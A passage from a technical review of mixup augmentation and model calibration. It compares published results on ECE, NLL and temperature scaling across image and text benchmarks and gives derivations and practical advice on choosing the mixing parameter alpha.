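Under the Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution, a weight $\lambda$ has density proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. When $\alpha$ is 1, all weights are equally likely. When $\alpha$ is below 1, most weights are near 0 or 1, so one image dominates the blend. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the weights are concentrated around 0.5.

| Alpha | Blends with at least 90% of one picture | Blends between 40:60 and 60:40 |
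|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 11% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 6% | 30% |

Raising alpha from 0.4 to 1 therefore more than halves the number of nearly clean pictures in training.

A blend can also land on a real example that has a different label, which is called manifold intrusion. Suppose each input is a single number, with trucks at −1, cats at 0 and ships at 1. An equal blend of a truck and a ship lies at 0 and is labeled half truck and half ship, but every real example at 0 is a cat, so the network's prediction there has to be a compromise between contradictory targets. Thulasidasan and colleagues connect manifold intrusion with underconfidence at large alpha, because blends are then closer to equal and tend to lie further from real pictures.

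Whether collisions occur depends on the data. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimise the loss on the original examples, but proves that it does minimise that loss under mild conditions. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes two remedies: AdaMixup learns which blending ratios are safe, and Local Mixup gives less weight to blends of pictures that are far apart.

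### Gains and losses on standard image collections

Thulasidasan and colleagues were the first to study what mixup does to calibration. They trained several convolutional networks on four small image collections, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, usually for 200 passes. They compared mixup with clean-data training, label smoothing and a penalty on confident predictions. Mixup generally gave the best calibration, with the lowest ECE at an alpha between 0.2 and 0.4. Their results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, show how much alpha matters:

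| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, alpha 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, alpha 1 | 96.0% | 10.0% | 79.5% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 95.5% | 8.9% | 79.1% | 6.6% |

Accuracy was almost the same at both mixing strengths, but on CIFAR-10 the stronger one produced five times the ECE. A developer who tuned alpha for accuracy alone could easily have picked either.

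The high ECE at an alpha of 1 comes from underconfidence. On CIFAR-10, a network that is right 96% of the time can be overconfident by at most 4 percentage points on average, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. If its ECE is 10%, at least 6 of those points must come from underconfidence.

The gains at moderate alpha are small, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary across repeated runs. Another table in its appendix lists a mixup network on CIFAR-100 with the same accuracy, 79.57%, but an ECE of 4.7% instead of 3.5%. If 4.7% is correct, moderate mixup barely changed calibration on CIFAR-100 in this experiment.

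The paper's most informative experiment tests blended pictures without blended labels. It trained the network on the same blends but gave each one the one-hot label of the picture with the larger share, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% truck was labeled cat. The network lost the calibration benefit, which shows that varied inputs are not enough and that much of the benefit comes from the soft labels.

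Soft labels also limit how low the training loss can go. At an alpha of 1, the average loss on blends of two different classes cannot fall below 0.5, even if the network predicts every blended label exactly. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained some networks for 1,000 passes through the data to see whether overconfidence would return. The training loss fell to zero without mixup but stayed well above zero with it, and the mixup networks' calibration error showed no upward trend.

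They also tested two larger networks on ImageNet, where mixup was about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the other methods. It was better calibrated than label smoothing on the 101-layer ResNeXt, but not on the 50-layer ResNet. Manifold mixup, a variant that blends the outputs of a network's internal layers instead of its inputs, worked less well when trained for the same length of time. On CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer network, it had an ECE of 22% after 200 passes through the training data, and it needed about 2,000 passes to match the accuracy of ordinary mixup.

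### Why another study found the opposite

Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, tested residual and densely connected networks on five datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the task in Birds and Cars is to identify the species of a bird or the model of a car. The table shows averages over all their networks, ordered by ECE after training on clean data.

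| Collection | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, mixup | ECE, clean | ECE, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 80.0% | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 96.0% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Birds | 78.5% | 79.6% | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| Cars | 86.7% | 86.7% | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 96.4% | 1.9% | 5.0% |

Mixup improved calibration, measured by ECE, only on CIFAR-100. The best and worst results were on the same datasets when measured by negative log-likelihood, which fell from 1.08 to 0.79 on CIFAR-100 and rose from 0.52 to 0.71 on Cars.

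Maroñas and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the earlier ones because they used deeper networks, such as a 101-layer ResNet. This explanation is not convincing, because Guo and colleagues found that depth makes networks more overconfident, and a more overconfident network should have more to gain from mixup. Maroñas and colleagues also suggest that the classes of CIFAR-100 happen to be related roughly linearly, as the blending formula assumes, but they do not test this.

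A simpler explanation is that the clean-trained networks differed in ECE. Those for CIFAR-100 were badly miscalibrated, so mixup had a lot of overconfidence to remove. Those for Birds and Cars were pretrained on ImageNet and already had an ECE of about 2% or less, so almost any loss of confidence made them worse. On Cars, accuracy with mixup was 86.7%, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 13.3%. The ECE was 18.1%, so some of it must come from underconfidence. If all of it does, the average confidence was only about 69%. The same arithmetic shows that mixup left the networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN at least partly underconfident.

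Alpha probably contributed as well. Maroñas and colleagues used the value from the original mixup paper where they could and otherwise searched for one on validation data. Thulasidasan and colleagues report that earlier work on the CIFAR datasets used an alpha of 1, and their own networks also became underconfident at that value.

The two papers' CIFAR-100 results are fairly consistent. In the earlier study, an alpha of 1 moved a network from an ECE of 4.9%, presumably overconfident, to 9.1%, underconfident, a shift of about 14 points. The same shift from 11.6% would leave a network underconfident by about 2 points, close to the 3.7% that the later study measured. This calculation is rough because it treats each ECE as lying wholly in one direction.

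Maroñas and colleagues also propose a fix, which adds a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is the squared difference between a batch's average confidence and its accuracy. Together with mixup, it reduced the average ECE to 2.8% on Cars, 5.0% on Birds and 1.6% on CIFAR-10. Without mixup, it had very little effect. A network that classifies nearly every training image correctly can match its confidence to its training accuracy by being nearly certain of every prediction.

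### A model in which mixup acts as a temperature

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proved that mixup can help or harm calibration depending on how many parameters a model has for each training example. They assume two equally common classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Each input is a list of $p$ numbers, normally distributed around a centre $\theta$ for the first class and $-\theta$ for the second. Setting the variance to 1 keeps the formulas short.

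From $n$ examples, the classifier estimates the centre and uses it to compute a probability for the first class:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i, \qquad p_1(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2\,\hat\theta^\top x)}.$$

The probability would be exactly right if $\hat\theta$ equalled $\theta$. With limited data, the estimate contains random noise, whose squared length is about $p/n$. The noise makes $\hat\theta$ longer without pointing it closer to the true centre, so the scores $\hat\theta^\top x$ come out too large. Multiplying every score by the following factor would correct them:

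$$r = \frac{\hat\theta^\top\theta}{\|\hat\theta\|^2} \approx \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\|\theta\|^2 + p/n}.$$

When the model has about as many parameters as examples, $r$ is well below 1 and the classifier is overconfident. When examples greatly outnumber parameters, $r$ is close to 1 and the classifier is already nearly calibrated.

Three theorems follow from this. First, if $p/n$ lies within a certain range of constants and the classes are not too far apart, some choice of Beta distribution makes mixup lower the ECE, with high probability for large $n$ and $p$. Second, if $p/n$ is close enough to zero, mixup with any fixed Beta distribution raises the ECE. Third, if the classes are far enough apart, increasing mixup slightly from zero lowers the ECE, and the reduction is greater when $p/n$ is larger.

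It is easy to work out how much mixup changes the classifier. For one value of $\lambda$, averaging over all pairs of blended examples gives

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde{x}_{ij}\,\tilde{y}_{ij} = \bigl[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\bigr]\hat\theta + 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\bar{x}\,\bar{y},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average input and the average label. If the training set contains equal numbers of both classes, $\bar{y}$ is zero and the last term disappears. The bracket equals $1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. For the Beta(alpha, alpha) distribution, the average of $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is $\alpha/(4\alpha+2)$, so

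$$\hat\theta_{\text{mix}} = \left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1}\right)\hat\theta = \frac{\alpha+1}{2\alpha+1}\,\hat\theta.$$

Mixup therefore multiplies every weight, and every score, by the same number. Temperature scaling does the same thing when it divides the logits by $T$, so each alpha corresponds to a temperature of $(2\alpha+1)/(\alpha+1)$:

| Alpha | Factor on the weights | Equivalent temperature |
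|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 1.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 2.00 |

For example, let $\|\theta\|^2 = 1$. With half as many parameters as examples, the correct factor $r$ is 2/3, and an alpha of 1 calibrates the classifier almost perfectly. With one parameter for every ten examples, $r$ is 0.91. An alpha of 1 overcorrects and leaves the classifier worse calibrated than before; the right alpha is about 0.11. With twice as many parameters as examples, $r$ is 1/3. No alpha can fully correct the classifier, because the factor mixup produces never drops below one half.

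The theorems compare mixup only with an uncorrected classifier, so they don't show that it is better than temperature scaling. In this model, both methods change confidence in the same way without changing any predicted class, but temperature scaling can also use temperatures of 2 or more. Mixup raises accuracy in real networks, so it must change more than the size of their logits, but this model can't show what else changes. The model also fits its classifier by averaging inputs, whereas a neural network is trained by minimising cross-entropy.

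*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example that uses cross-entropy. The input is either −1 or 1, and the label is positive in a quarter of the cases at −1 and three quarters of the cases at 1. A logistic model with two parameters, trained on the clean data, reproduces these frequencies exactly. Mixup with an alpha of 1 flattens the model's slope, so the model becomes underconfident. The effect is tiny in this example, where the prediction at 1 falls from 75% to about 74.8% if both inputs are equally common.

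Zhang and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an alpha of 1. They varied the width from 10 to 3,000 units per layer and the depth from 1 to 24 hidden layers. Mixup reduced ECE for the larger networks and sometimes raised it for the small ones, which is consistent with the theorems.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much mixup will help. The networks that Maroñas and colleagues used for Cars had far more parameters than there were training photographs, which would suggest a large benefit. But pretraining had left them with little overconfidence, and mixup did serious harm. Measuring the clean-trained network's confidence on validation data is easier and more reliable than counting parameters.

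### Mixup for text

Words can't be averaged directly, so mixup for text blends the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested this with a small convolutional network on three datasets covering film reviews and types of question, and mixup improved calibration on all three.

Pretrained language models gave the opposite result. Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, fine-tuned two early models, BERT and RoBERTa, with an alpha of 0.4. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), recognising duplicate questions (QQP), and choosing the most likely continuation of a description (SWAG). The table shows BERT's averages over five runs, except for the clean-data figures, which come from an earlier study with the same training settings.

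| Task | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, plain mixup | ECE, plain mixup | Accuracy, guided mixup | ECE, guided mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.0% | 2.5% | 88.8% | 7.7% | 90.0% | 1.3% |
| QQP | 90.3% | 2.7% | 89.1% | 9.0% | 90.1% | 2.1% |
| SWAG | 79.4% | 2.5% | 75.0% | 7.1% | 78.9% | 2.0% |

Plain mixup roughly tripled the ECE and lowered accuracy on every task. It also raised RoBERTa's ECE, from 1.9% to 7.7% on SNLI. The pretrained networks started with little miscalibration, as with Cars and Birds. An alpha of 0.4, which had worked well for small image networks, was too high for them.

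The guided version of mixup selects which examples to blend. A first training run measures how far the correct class's logit exceeds the others for each example, averaged over training, and the median splits the examples into an easy half and a hard half. Each example is then blended with two from the other half, the most similar and the least similar to it, based on the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The blending takes place in the network's final internal representation.

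Park and Caragea credit the choice of pairs, but their guided version also gives blends much less weight than plain mixup does. It puts 80% of the loss weight on the original examples and only 10% on each blend. In a variant with label smoothing, replacing the easy and hard halves with random ones while keeping these weights raised ECE from 1.9% to 2.7% on SNLI and from 1.7% to 4.4% on QQP. Plain mixup with label smoothing had 7.9% and 9.7%. The pairing seems to help, but the lower weight on blends and where the blending happens may account for more of the improvement. Much of the guided version's advantage over clean-data training also disappears after temperature scaling.

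### Recent uses

Mixup is a more natural fit when overconfidence harms training itself. In semi-supervised learning, only a few images have labels, and the network labels the rest with its own confident predictions and then trains on them. Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found in *CalibrateMix* that two popular methods of this kind were right less than 65% of the time on CIFAR-100 when their confidence exceeded 90%. Late in training, more than 13% of the unlabelled images in use still had wrong predicted labels.

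*CalibrateMix* pairs easy labelled images with hard unlabelled ones, and hard labelled images with easy unlabelled ones, so a mixed image never combines two labels that the network guessed. The table shows the ECE on CIFAR-100 for FixMatch, one of the two methods.

| Labelled pictures per class | FixMatch alone | With random mixup | With *CalibrateMix* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.9% | 38.1% | 35.4% |
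| 25 | 21.2% | 14.8% | 12.7% |
| 100 | 15.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

With 100 labels per class, random pairing did just as well as the careful pairing in *CalibrateMix*, and with 25 it had a lower error rate, 27.2% against 28.3%. Careful pairing helped calibration more when labels were scarce, though with only four labels per class no version was close to calibrated. These results partly fit the earlier theory of Zhang and colleagues, who proved in a two-class model that training on guessed labels can worsen calibration and that mixup in the last step can reduce the damage.

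Rahman and colleagues say they set the mixing coefficient to 0.4, as in earlier work. But their formulas use this coefficient as the blending weight itself, whereas the earlier work set alpha to 0.4. A fixed weight of 0.4 makes every blend 40:60, while with an alpha of 0.4 only about one blend in nine is at least that even. Anyone copying a mixup setting from a paper should check which quantity it refers to.

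Multi-exit networks also rely on confidence while they run. They contain several classifiers at increasing depth, and they stop at the first one whose confidence passes a threshold, which saves computation on easy pictures. An overconfident early classifier stops too soon. Severino de Araujo, Hollard and colleagues (2026), in *ADC-RANet*, added mixup with an alpha of 2 to a network with eight such exits. On CIFAR-100 with a threshold of 80%, it changed the decisions as follows:

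| | Clean data | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that stop at the first exit | 58.0% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy on those pictures | 87.7% | 95.1% |
| Pictures that reach the last exit | 5.3% | 24.8% |
| Accuracy on those pictures | 26.7% | 42.2% |

Combining all eight exits gives an overall accuracy of about 76.5% with mixup and 73.7% without. Most of this gain probably comes from better classification, because mixup raised the last exit's accuracy on the full test set by 2 percentage points. The drawback is that nearly five times as many images go through the whole network with mixup.

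Severino de Araujo and colleagues report that with an alpha of 2, confidence at the last exit still exceeded accuracy by 11 points, down from 40, although an alpha that high might be expected to make a network badly underconfident. These gaps cannot refer to the full test set, because the clean-trained network's last exit was 74.3% accurate there and so could be overconfident by at most 26 points. They match the accuracies of the pictures that stop at each exit. The pictures that reach the last exit were difficult for every earlier classifier, and a network can be overconfident on them but underconfident on average, so the result is a weak argument for using an alpha of 2 in an ordinary classifier.

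*Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) describes underconfidence after mixup as a common problem and calibration as very sensitive to alpha. Its method freezes the trained network's features and trains a new final layer with random masking. This improved calibration and made it less dependent on alpha, but requires a second stage of training.

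### Choosing alpha

No value of alpha is safe for every network, but a small search is usually enough to find a reasonable one.

1. Train the clean-data baseline and subtract its accuracy from its average confidence on the validation set. A clearly positive difference means that mixup has some overconfidence to remove. If the difference is near zero or negative, as it often is for pretrained networks, mixup may still improve accuracy but will probably make the network underconfident.

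2. Train with alpha at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, using the same schedule and at least three random seeds for each. For a pretrained network or a language model, start with the smallest values.

3. Evaluate every network on unblended validation pictures. Training losses are not comparable between different alphas, because softer labels raise the lowest loss that a network can reach.

4. Discard the values that cost accuracy, then choose the one with the lowest validation NLL. Check the choice against ECE and the signed difference between confidence and accuracy. Accuracy alone is not enough to choose alpha, as the ResNet-18 results show. If temperature scaling will follow, compare the NLL after scaling, since the best alpha may then be larger.

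5. Use the sign of the difference to refine the search. If the network is still overconfident, try a larger alpha. If it is underconfident, try a smaller one, or keep part of the loss on unblended examples, as Park and Caragea did with 80% of it. If even an alpha of 0.1 makes calibration worse and accuracy no better, train on clean data.

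## Using mixup together with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes far less compute than mixup, which needs a new training run for every value of alpha. Fitting separate temperatures to the mixup network and the clean-trained network usually removes mixup's advantage in ECE. Mixup keeps any advantage in accuracy, which often makes its probabilities more useful overall.

### Results before and after scaling

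Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, trained residual networks with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on four image datasets. They trained each network on clean data and with mixup at an alpha of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which gives 48 comparisons between mixup and clean training, each averaged over three runs. Before temperature scaling, ECE was lower with mixup in 29 of the 48 comparisons. After scaling, it was lower with mixup in 7, tied in 2 and higher in 39. The table shows ECE before and after scaling, in per cent, averaged over the four networks.

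| Collection | Clean data | Alpha 0.1 | Alpha 0.5 | Alpha 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.5 → 0.76 | 2.4 → 1.04 | 9.5 → 1.23 | 13.8 → 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 → 0.73 | 2.5 → 1.08 | 6.5 → 1.08 | 11.3 → 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.8 → 2.51 | 5.2 → 1.67 | 5.6 → 2.41 | 8.9 → 2.61 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.5 → 1.31 | 9.1 → 1.56 | 3.3 → 1.53 | 6.3 → 1.85 |

Mixup looked most useful on Tiny-ImageNet, where an alpha of 0.5 cut ECE from 21.5% to 3.3%. Temperature scaling without mixup cut it to 1.3%.

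CIFAR-100 is the exception. At an alpha of 0.1, all four mixup networks were still better calibrated after scaling, with ECEs between 1.4% and 1.9%, compared with 2.4% to 2.6% for networks trained on clean data. At the two larger alphas, only the 18-layer network kept this advantage.

The penalty elsewhere is small. In these averages, mixup never costs more than about half a percentage point of ECE after scaling. The paper's appendix also gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) after scaling, which takes accuracy into account too. These are the averages for an alpha of 1:

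| Collection | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, mixup | Scaled NLL, clean | Scaled NLL, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.9% | 95.5% | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 96.2% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.9% | 78.5% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.8% | 46.4% | 2.31 | 2.94 |

The scaled NLL improves or worsens with accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, the results differ by network depth, which the average doesn't show. The two shallower networks gained between one and two points of accuracy and had about the same NLL as before, while the 110-layer network lost six points and its NLL rose from 2.28 to 3.44.

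Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, found the same conflict between measures with a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, mixup with an alpha of 1 had a higher ECE than clean-data training (1.4% against 0.8%) but a lower Brier score (0.065 against 0.081) and a lower NLL (0.164 against 0.175). The mixup network separates the classes better, and this outweighs its slightly larger calibration error. Someone who uses the probabilities to weigh the consequences of a decision should therefore prefer the mixup network here, despite its higher ECE.

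*RankMixup* (Noh, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports less one-sided results. It compared clean-data training with mixup at an alpha of 0.2, and mixup had the lower ECE after temperature scaling in three of six cases. Two of the three were on Tiny-ImageNet, where scaling did not change the clean-trained networks' ECEs of 3.2% and 3.5%. Wang and colleagues got their clean-trained networks down to about 1.3% on the same dataset, so the clean baseline in *RankMixup* may have been weaker than it needed to be.

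The choice of temperature scaling as the correction doesn't explain the pattern either. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the network's accuracy on validation examples of similar confidence. With this correction instead, mixup was still worse than clean-data training in 15 of the 18 cases in the appendix.

### Why softer labels can leave less to correct

Wang and colleagues blame mixup's labels. A blend of 30% cat and 70% truck is the same as a blend of 70% truck and 30% cat, so we can always list the picture with the larger share first. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the average size of that larger share, and let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the average picture and the average label in the training set. Then every blend can be written as

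$$\tilde{x}_i = \bar{x} + \bar\lambda(x_i-\bar{x}) + \varepsilon^x_i, \qquad \tilde{y}_i = \bar{y} + \bar\lambda(y_i-\bar{y}) + \varepsilon^y_i,$$

where the $\varepsilon$ terms are random and average to zero. Mixup thus pulls every picture and every label towards the mean, and then adds noise.

With ten equally common classes, pulling a label towards the mean is the same as label smoothing. At an alpha of 1, the larger share averages 0.75, so the average target for a picture's own class is $0.1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.775$:

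| Alpha | Average larger share | Average target, own class | Average target, each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 94.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 83.6% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 77.5% | 2.5% |

An alpha of 1 therefore corresponds to a smoothing strength of 0.25, well above the usual 0.01 to 0.1.

A temperature below 1 can reverse a uniform loss of confidence, but if the network learns to give nearly the same confidence to easy and hard pictures, no single temperature can restore the difference. Suppose it gives 78% confidence to easy pictures, on which it is right 99% of the time, and 76% to hard ones, on which it is right 80% of the time. If the two groups are equally large, the network is right about 90% of the time, and a temperature of about 0.8 raises its average confidence to match. But the easy pictures then get 90% and the hard ones 89%, so the network is underconfident by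 nine points on the easy pictures and overconfident by nine on the hard ones.

To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues trained four partial versions of mixup. The table gives averages over the four networks on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Pictures | Labels | Accuracy | Scaled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Unaltered | One-hot | 74.9% | 2.5% |
| Full mixup, alpha 1 | Blended | Blended | 78.5% | 2.6% |
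| Shrinkage without noise | Pulled towards the mean | Pulled towards the mean | 71.0% | 4.7% |
| Labels only | Unaltered | Blended | 76.4% | 4.1% |
| Within one class | Blended | One-hot | 73.8% | 1.8% |
| Pictures only | Blended | One-hot | 75.1% | 2.0% |

Both versions that used soft labels without a matching blend in the image were much worse calibrated than clean-data training. The two versions with one-hot labels were better calibrated but lost nearly all of mixup's accuracy gain. The pattern in ECE was the same on SVHN and CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, the one-hot versions were slightly worse calibrated than clean-data training and lost three to four points of accuracy.

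This seems to contradict Thulasidasan and colleagues, who found that mixup lost its calibration benefit when the blended images had one-hot labels. However, they measured ECE without temperature scaling. One-hot labels leave a network overconfident in a way that temperature scaling can correct well.

Soft labels are probably not harmful in themselves. Full mixup's labels are as soft as those in the labels-only version, yet its scaled ECE on CIFAR-100 was 2.6%, compared with 4.1% for labels-only. In full mixup, the picture contains visible evidence for the soft label, such as a faint truck, which is missing in the labels-only version.

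Focal loss also fits the explanation poorly. It too holds confidence down, by reducing the weight of examples that the network already classifies confidently. In the appendix, label smoothing of 0.1 raised the scaled ECE of the 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 2.6% to 3.4%, but focal loss at its strongest setting lowered it to 1.0%. On CIFAR-10, both methods raised it. So discouraging confidence during training can help or harm the scaled result, depending on the method and the data.

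### When one temperature is not enough

Chidambaram and Ge (2023) argue in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that temperature scaling can fail where mixup succeeds. They consider overlapping classes, where some inputs can belong to either of two classes. In their simplest example, each input is a point on a line, and each class occupies an interval of length one. The classes come in pairs whose intervals partly overlap, and the pairs lie far apart.

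Suppose cat and dog are one overlapping pair among ten classes, and a point in their overlap is equally likely to be either. Each training example there has only one label, and a network that trains for long enough fits that label. Close to an example labelled "cat", it might give cat a logit of 10 and every other class a logit of 0. The table shows how different temperatures change this prediction when the true probabilities of cat and dog are both one half.

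| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Each of the other eight | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 5.00 |
| 4.55 (the best) | 50% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 1.79 |
| Very high | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.30 |
| True probabilities | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |

Dog has the same logit as ship and truck, so no temperature can make dog more probable than either of them. With $k$ classes, the lowest loss that any temperature can give at this point is $\ln 2 + \tfrac12\ln(k-1)$. For a thousand classes this is 4.15, while the true probabilities would still give 0.69.

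The theorem generalises this. Even if the temperature is chosen with knowledge of the true probabilities, the error remaining after temperature scaling is at least of order $(s - 1/k)\ln k$, where $s$ is the share of each stretch that overlaps with the other class. When $k$ is large, the scaled network does no better, up to a constant factor, than one that gives every class the same probability.

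Mixup does better here because a point in the overlap lies between cats and dogs, so many blends produce it, some mostly cat and some mostly dog. A network that fits all these blends has to give both classes a substantial probability. Chidambaram and Ge prove that such a network's error stays below a constant, regardless of how many classes there are or how much they overlap.

The proof applies to a form of mixup that combines only points that lie close together, so a photograph of a cat would never be mixed with one of a ship. It also combines $d+1$ examples at once for inputs made of $d$ numbers. A CIFAR photograph contains 3,072 numbers, so each mixture would need 3,073 photographs. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that pairs are enough for real networks. The theorem does not guarantee good calibration, because it only keeps the error below a constant, which may not be near zero.

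The result for clean-data training also assumes that the logits of all the wrong classes stay within a fixed distance of each other. To support their assumptions, Chidambaram and Ge report that the largest logit on CIFAR-10 training images averaged 14.6 and the second largest 0.4. These averages show a wide gap below the top class, but not whether the remaining logits are close together. A network that has learned that cats look more like dogs than like ships will give a cat image a higher logit for dog than for ship, and a higher temperature can then make this difference visible in the predicted probabilities.

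### Testing the label-noise experiments

Chidambaram and Ge also report that training on clean data with temperature scaling did far worse than mixup in some experiments. In one set, they drew two classes from overlapping normal distributions in 300 dimensions. In another, they randomly paired the classes of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and switched 0%, 25% or 50% of each class's labels to its partner's. They trained a 50-layer ResNeXt for 200 passes and set aside a tenth of the data to fit the temperature.

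We can check these results without repeating them. At a very high temperature, all $k$ classes get nearly equal probabilities, so the loss is close to $\ln k$ whatever the labels are. A well-fitted temperature should therefore never leave the loss much above $\ln k$. Many of the reported losses are well above it:

| Task | $\ln k$ | Clean data, scaled | Mixup, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two normal distributions, large overlap | 0.69 | 3.73 | 0.75 |
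| Two normal distributions, near-total overlap | 0.69 | 4.30 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, no labels switched | 2.30 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, half switched | 2.30 | 5.95 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-100, no labels switched | 4.61 | 5.50 | 2.46 |
| CIFAR-100, half switched | 4.61 | 8.02 | 3.54 |
| SVHN, half switched | 2.30 | 4.18 | 1.50 |

The temperatures in these experiments were evidently far from optimal. As further evidence, scaling divided the clean-trained network's loss by only about 1.1 in all nine combinations of image dataset and label noise. When confident mistakes dominate the loss, dividing the logits by $T$ divides the loss by roughly $T$, so the fitted temperatures were probably all close to 1.1. The fitting procedure may have stopped soon after it started.

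In the two tasks with normal distributions, plain mixup also had a loss above 0.69, which is worse than predicting 50% for each class every time. When the classes overlap almost completely, there is almost nothing to learn, because even the best possible classifier would be right only about 53% of the time.

The clean baseline was also unusually weak. Chidambaram and Ge trained without ordinary data augmentation or weight decay because their theory concerns networks that fit every training label. With no labels switched, their clean-trained network had an ECE of 23% on CIFAR-10 before temperature scaling, compared with less than 4% for Wang and colleagues' networks.

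The theorem assumes the ideal temperature, so none of this affects it. Mixup may still have a real advantage over scaling when many labels are ambiguous or wrong, but these experiments don't establish it. A developer can check any scaled network the same way. If the validation NLL is above $\ln k$, the temperature needs refitting.

### Unmixing the outputs during training

If soft labels are the problem, one solution is to blend the pictures but train on the original labels. The pictures-only version did this crudely, by labelling a blend of cat and truck "cat". Wang and colleagues propose mixup inference in training, which recovers a separate output for each picture before computing the loss. For a cat picture $x_a$ and a truck picture $x_b$, a training step works as follows.

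1. Draw a weight $\lambda_1$ between 0.5 and 1 and a weight $\lambda_2$ between 0 and 0.5.
2. Blend the same two pictures twice, once with each weight for the cat picture.
3. Run both blends through the network to get two sets of logits, $z_1$ and $z_2$.
4. Assume that the logits of a blend are the same weighted average of the logits of its two pictures. Solving the two equations gives

$$z_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)z_1 - (1-\lambda_1)z_2}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}, \qquad z_b = \frac{\lambda_1 z_2 - \lambda_2 z_1}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}.$$

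5. Compute the ordinary cross-entropy of $z_a$ against a one-hot cat label and of $z_b$ against a one-hot truck label, and add the two.

For example, suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the blends have cat logits of 5 and −1. The recovered cat logit is $(0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 1)/0.6 = 7$ for the cat picture and −3 for the truck picture.

Real networks are not exactly linear, and dividing by $\lambda_1-\lambda_2$ magnifies the error when the two weights are close. One version therefore keeps the weights at least 0.5 apart, and unmixes and remixes the network's internal features after every block of layers. On CIFAR-100, this version had an average accuracy of 78.3% and a scaled ECE of 2.0%, so it kept nearly all of mixup's accuracy and was better calibrated than clean-data training. Its scaled NLL was 0.78, compared with 0.88 for mixup and 0.94 for clean data. On the other three datasets,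 it improved ECE over clean-data training by about 0.1 points or less.

Wang and colleagues also tried unmixing at test time on networks trained with ordinary mixup. They blended each test picture with 15 randomly chosen pictures and averaged the recovered outputs. This lowered the scaled ECE of the 152-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 3.5% to 1.7%. But it takes at least 15 runs of the network per prediction, and averaging several independently trained networks worked about as well with the same amount of computation.

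### Ranking confidences

Noh and colleagues use only unblended images with one-hot labels to train their network to classify. They use blended images, without blended labels, only to teach it which inputs should get higher confidence. An unblended image of a cat should get higher confidence than a blend of a cat and a truck, and a 90:10 blend should get higher confidence than a 60:40 one.

Their simpler loss compares the confidence $c$ on a picture with the confidence $\tilde{c}$ on one blend of it:

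$$L = \max(0,\ \tilde{c} - c + m).$$

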